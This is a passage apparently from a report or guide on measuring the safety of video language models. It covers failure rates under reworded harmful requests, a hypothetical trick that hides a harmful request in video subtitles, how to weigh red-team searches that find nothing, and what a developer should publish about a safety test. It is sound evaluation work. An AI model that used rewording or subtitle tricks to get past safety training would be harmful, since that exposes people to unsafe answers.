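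The Challenge set gives a rough idea of how much a user can gain by rewording requests. The trained LLaVA gave 50 unsafe answers to the Base questions and 194 to the rewritten versions. A user who tried both wordings of every request would therefore get an unsafe answer to between 194 and 244 of the 1,380 requests (14% to 18%), depending on how many got unsafe answers in both forms. The annotators didn't tailor their wording to this model, so someone who could see its answers and try a third or fourth version would probably get more.

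No random sample can rule out a weakness that is rare in ordinary use but easy to find on purpose. Suppose a model always gives an unsafe answer when the harmful request appears as a subtitle in the video, and one request in 100,000 takes this form. A test of 1,380 random requests has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them, but once somebody posts the trick online, anyone can use it to make the model fail every time.

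Testing for this requires a search, and Kaur explains how to judge a search that finds nothing. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the same search succeeds against unsafe models than against safe ones. If a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt is 9 times as likely when the model is safe as when it is unsafe. If the team also breaks 85% of safe models, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and few teams have tested enough models to know their own. A team's results also apply only to attack methods like the ones it used.

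### What to publish

A published result should include the conditions that the guarantee depends on. Here is an invented statement for a test of 2,000 harmful questions:

> After safety training, the model gave unsafe answers to 80 of 2,000 harmful questions, down from 620 before training. This is a failure rate of 4.0% (95% interval 2.9% to 5.1%, allowing for four questions per video). The questions concern 500 videos drawn at random from public uploads in 12 scene categories. Neither these videos nor any known copies of them appear in the safety training data. The developer removed 18 training videos after a search for copies, which found 90% of known copies, so about two may remain. The developer ran the final model on this test once and did not use the test to choose settings. Human readers confirmed all 80 failures and found 4 more in a random sample of 400 answers that the judge had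 labelled safe, which suggests a true failure rate of about 5%. The model refused 6% of the matching harmless questions. These figures do not apply to private footage, other kinds of scene, or people who deliberately search for failures.

The interval assumes a correlation of 0.2 between questions about the same video, which gives a design effect of 1.6. It accounts for uncertainty from sampling questions but not for the judge's errors, so the statement gives those separately.

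Readers can check such a statement only if the developer also publishes the records behind it:

| Record | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source video IDs, upload dates and group numbers | Look for overlap with other training data and recalculate the clustered interval |
| Duplicate checks, similarity thresholds and share of known copies found | Estimate how many copies remain |
| Number of videos and questions removed, and whether from training or test | See whether removals changed the mix of scenes and harms |
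| Number of questions and source videos in each cell | Calculate bounds for the scenes and harms that matter to them |
| Result for every item, before and after training | Compare models question by question and apply other weights |
| Judge model, its instructions and the human labels | Correct the failure rate for the judge's mistakes |
| Number of models run on the test and how their scores were used | Allow for the choice of the best result |
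| Model version, instructions and frame sampling | Repeat the test under the same conditions |

A developer that wants to keep the test private can't publish the video IDs or the questions, but it can publish each item's result with a random item number and a group number, which is enough to recalculate the intervals. An outside organisation can hold the list of IDs and compare it with other developers' training data on request.
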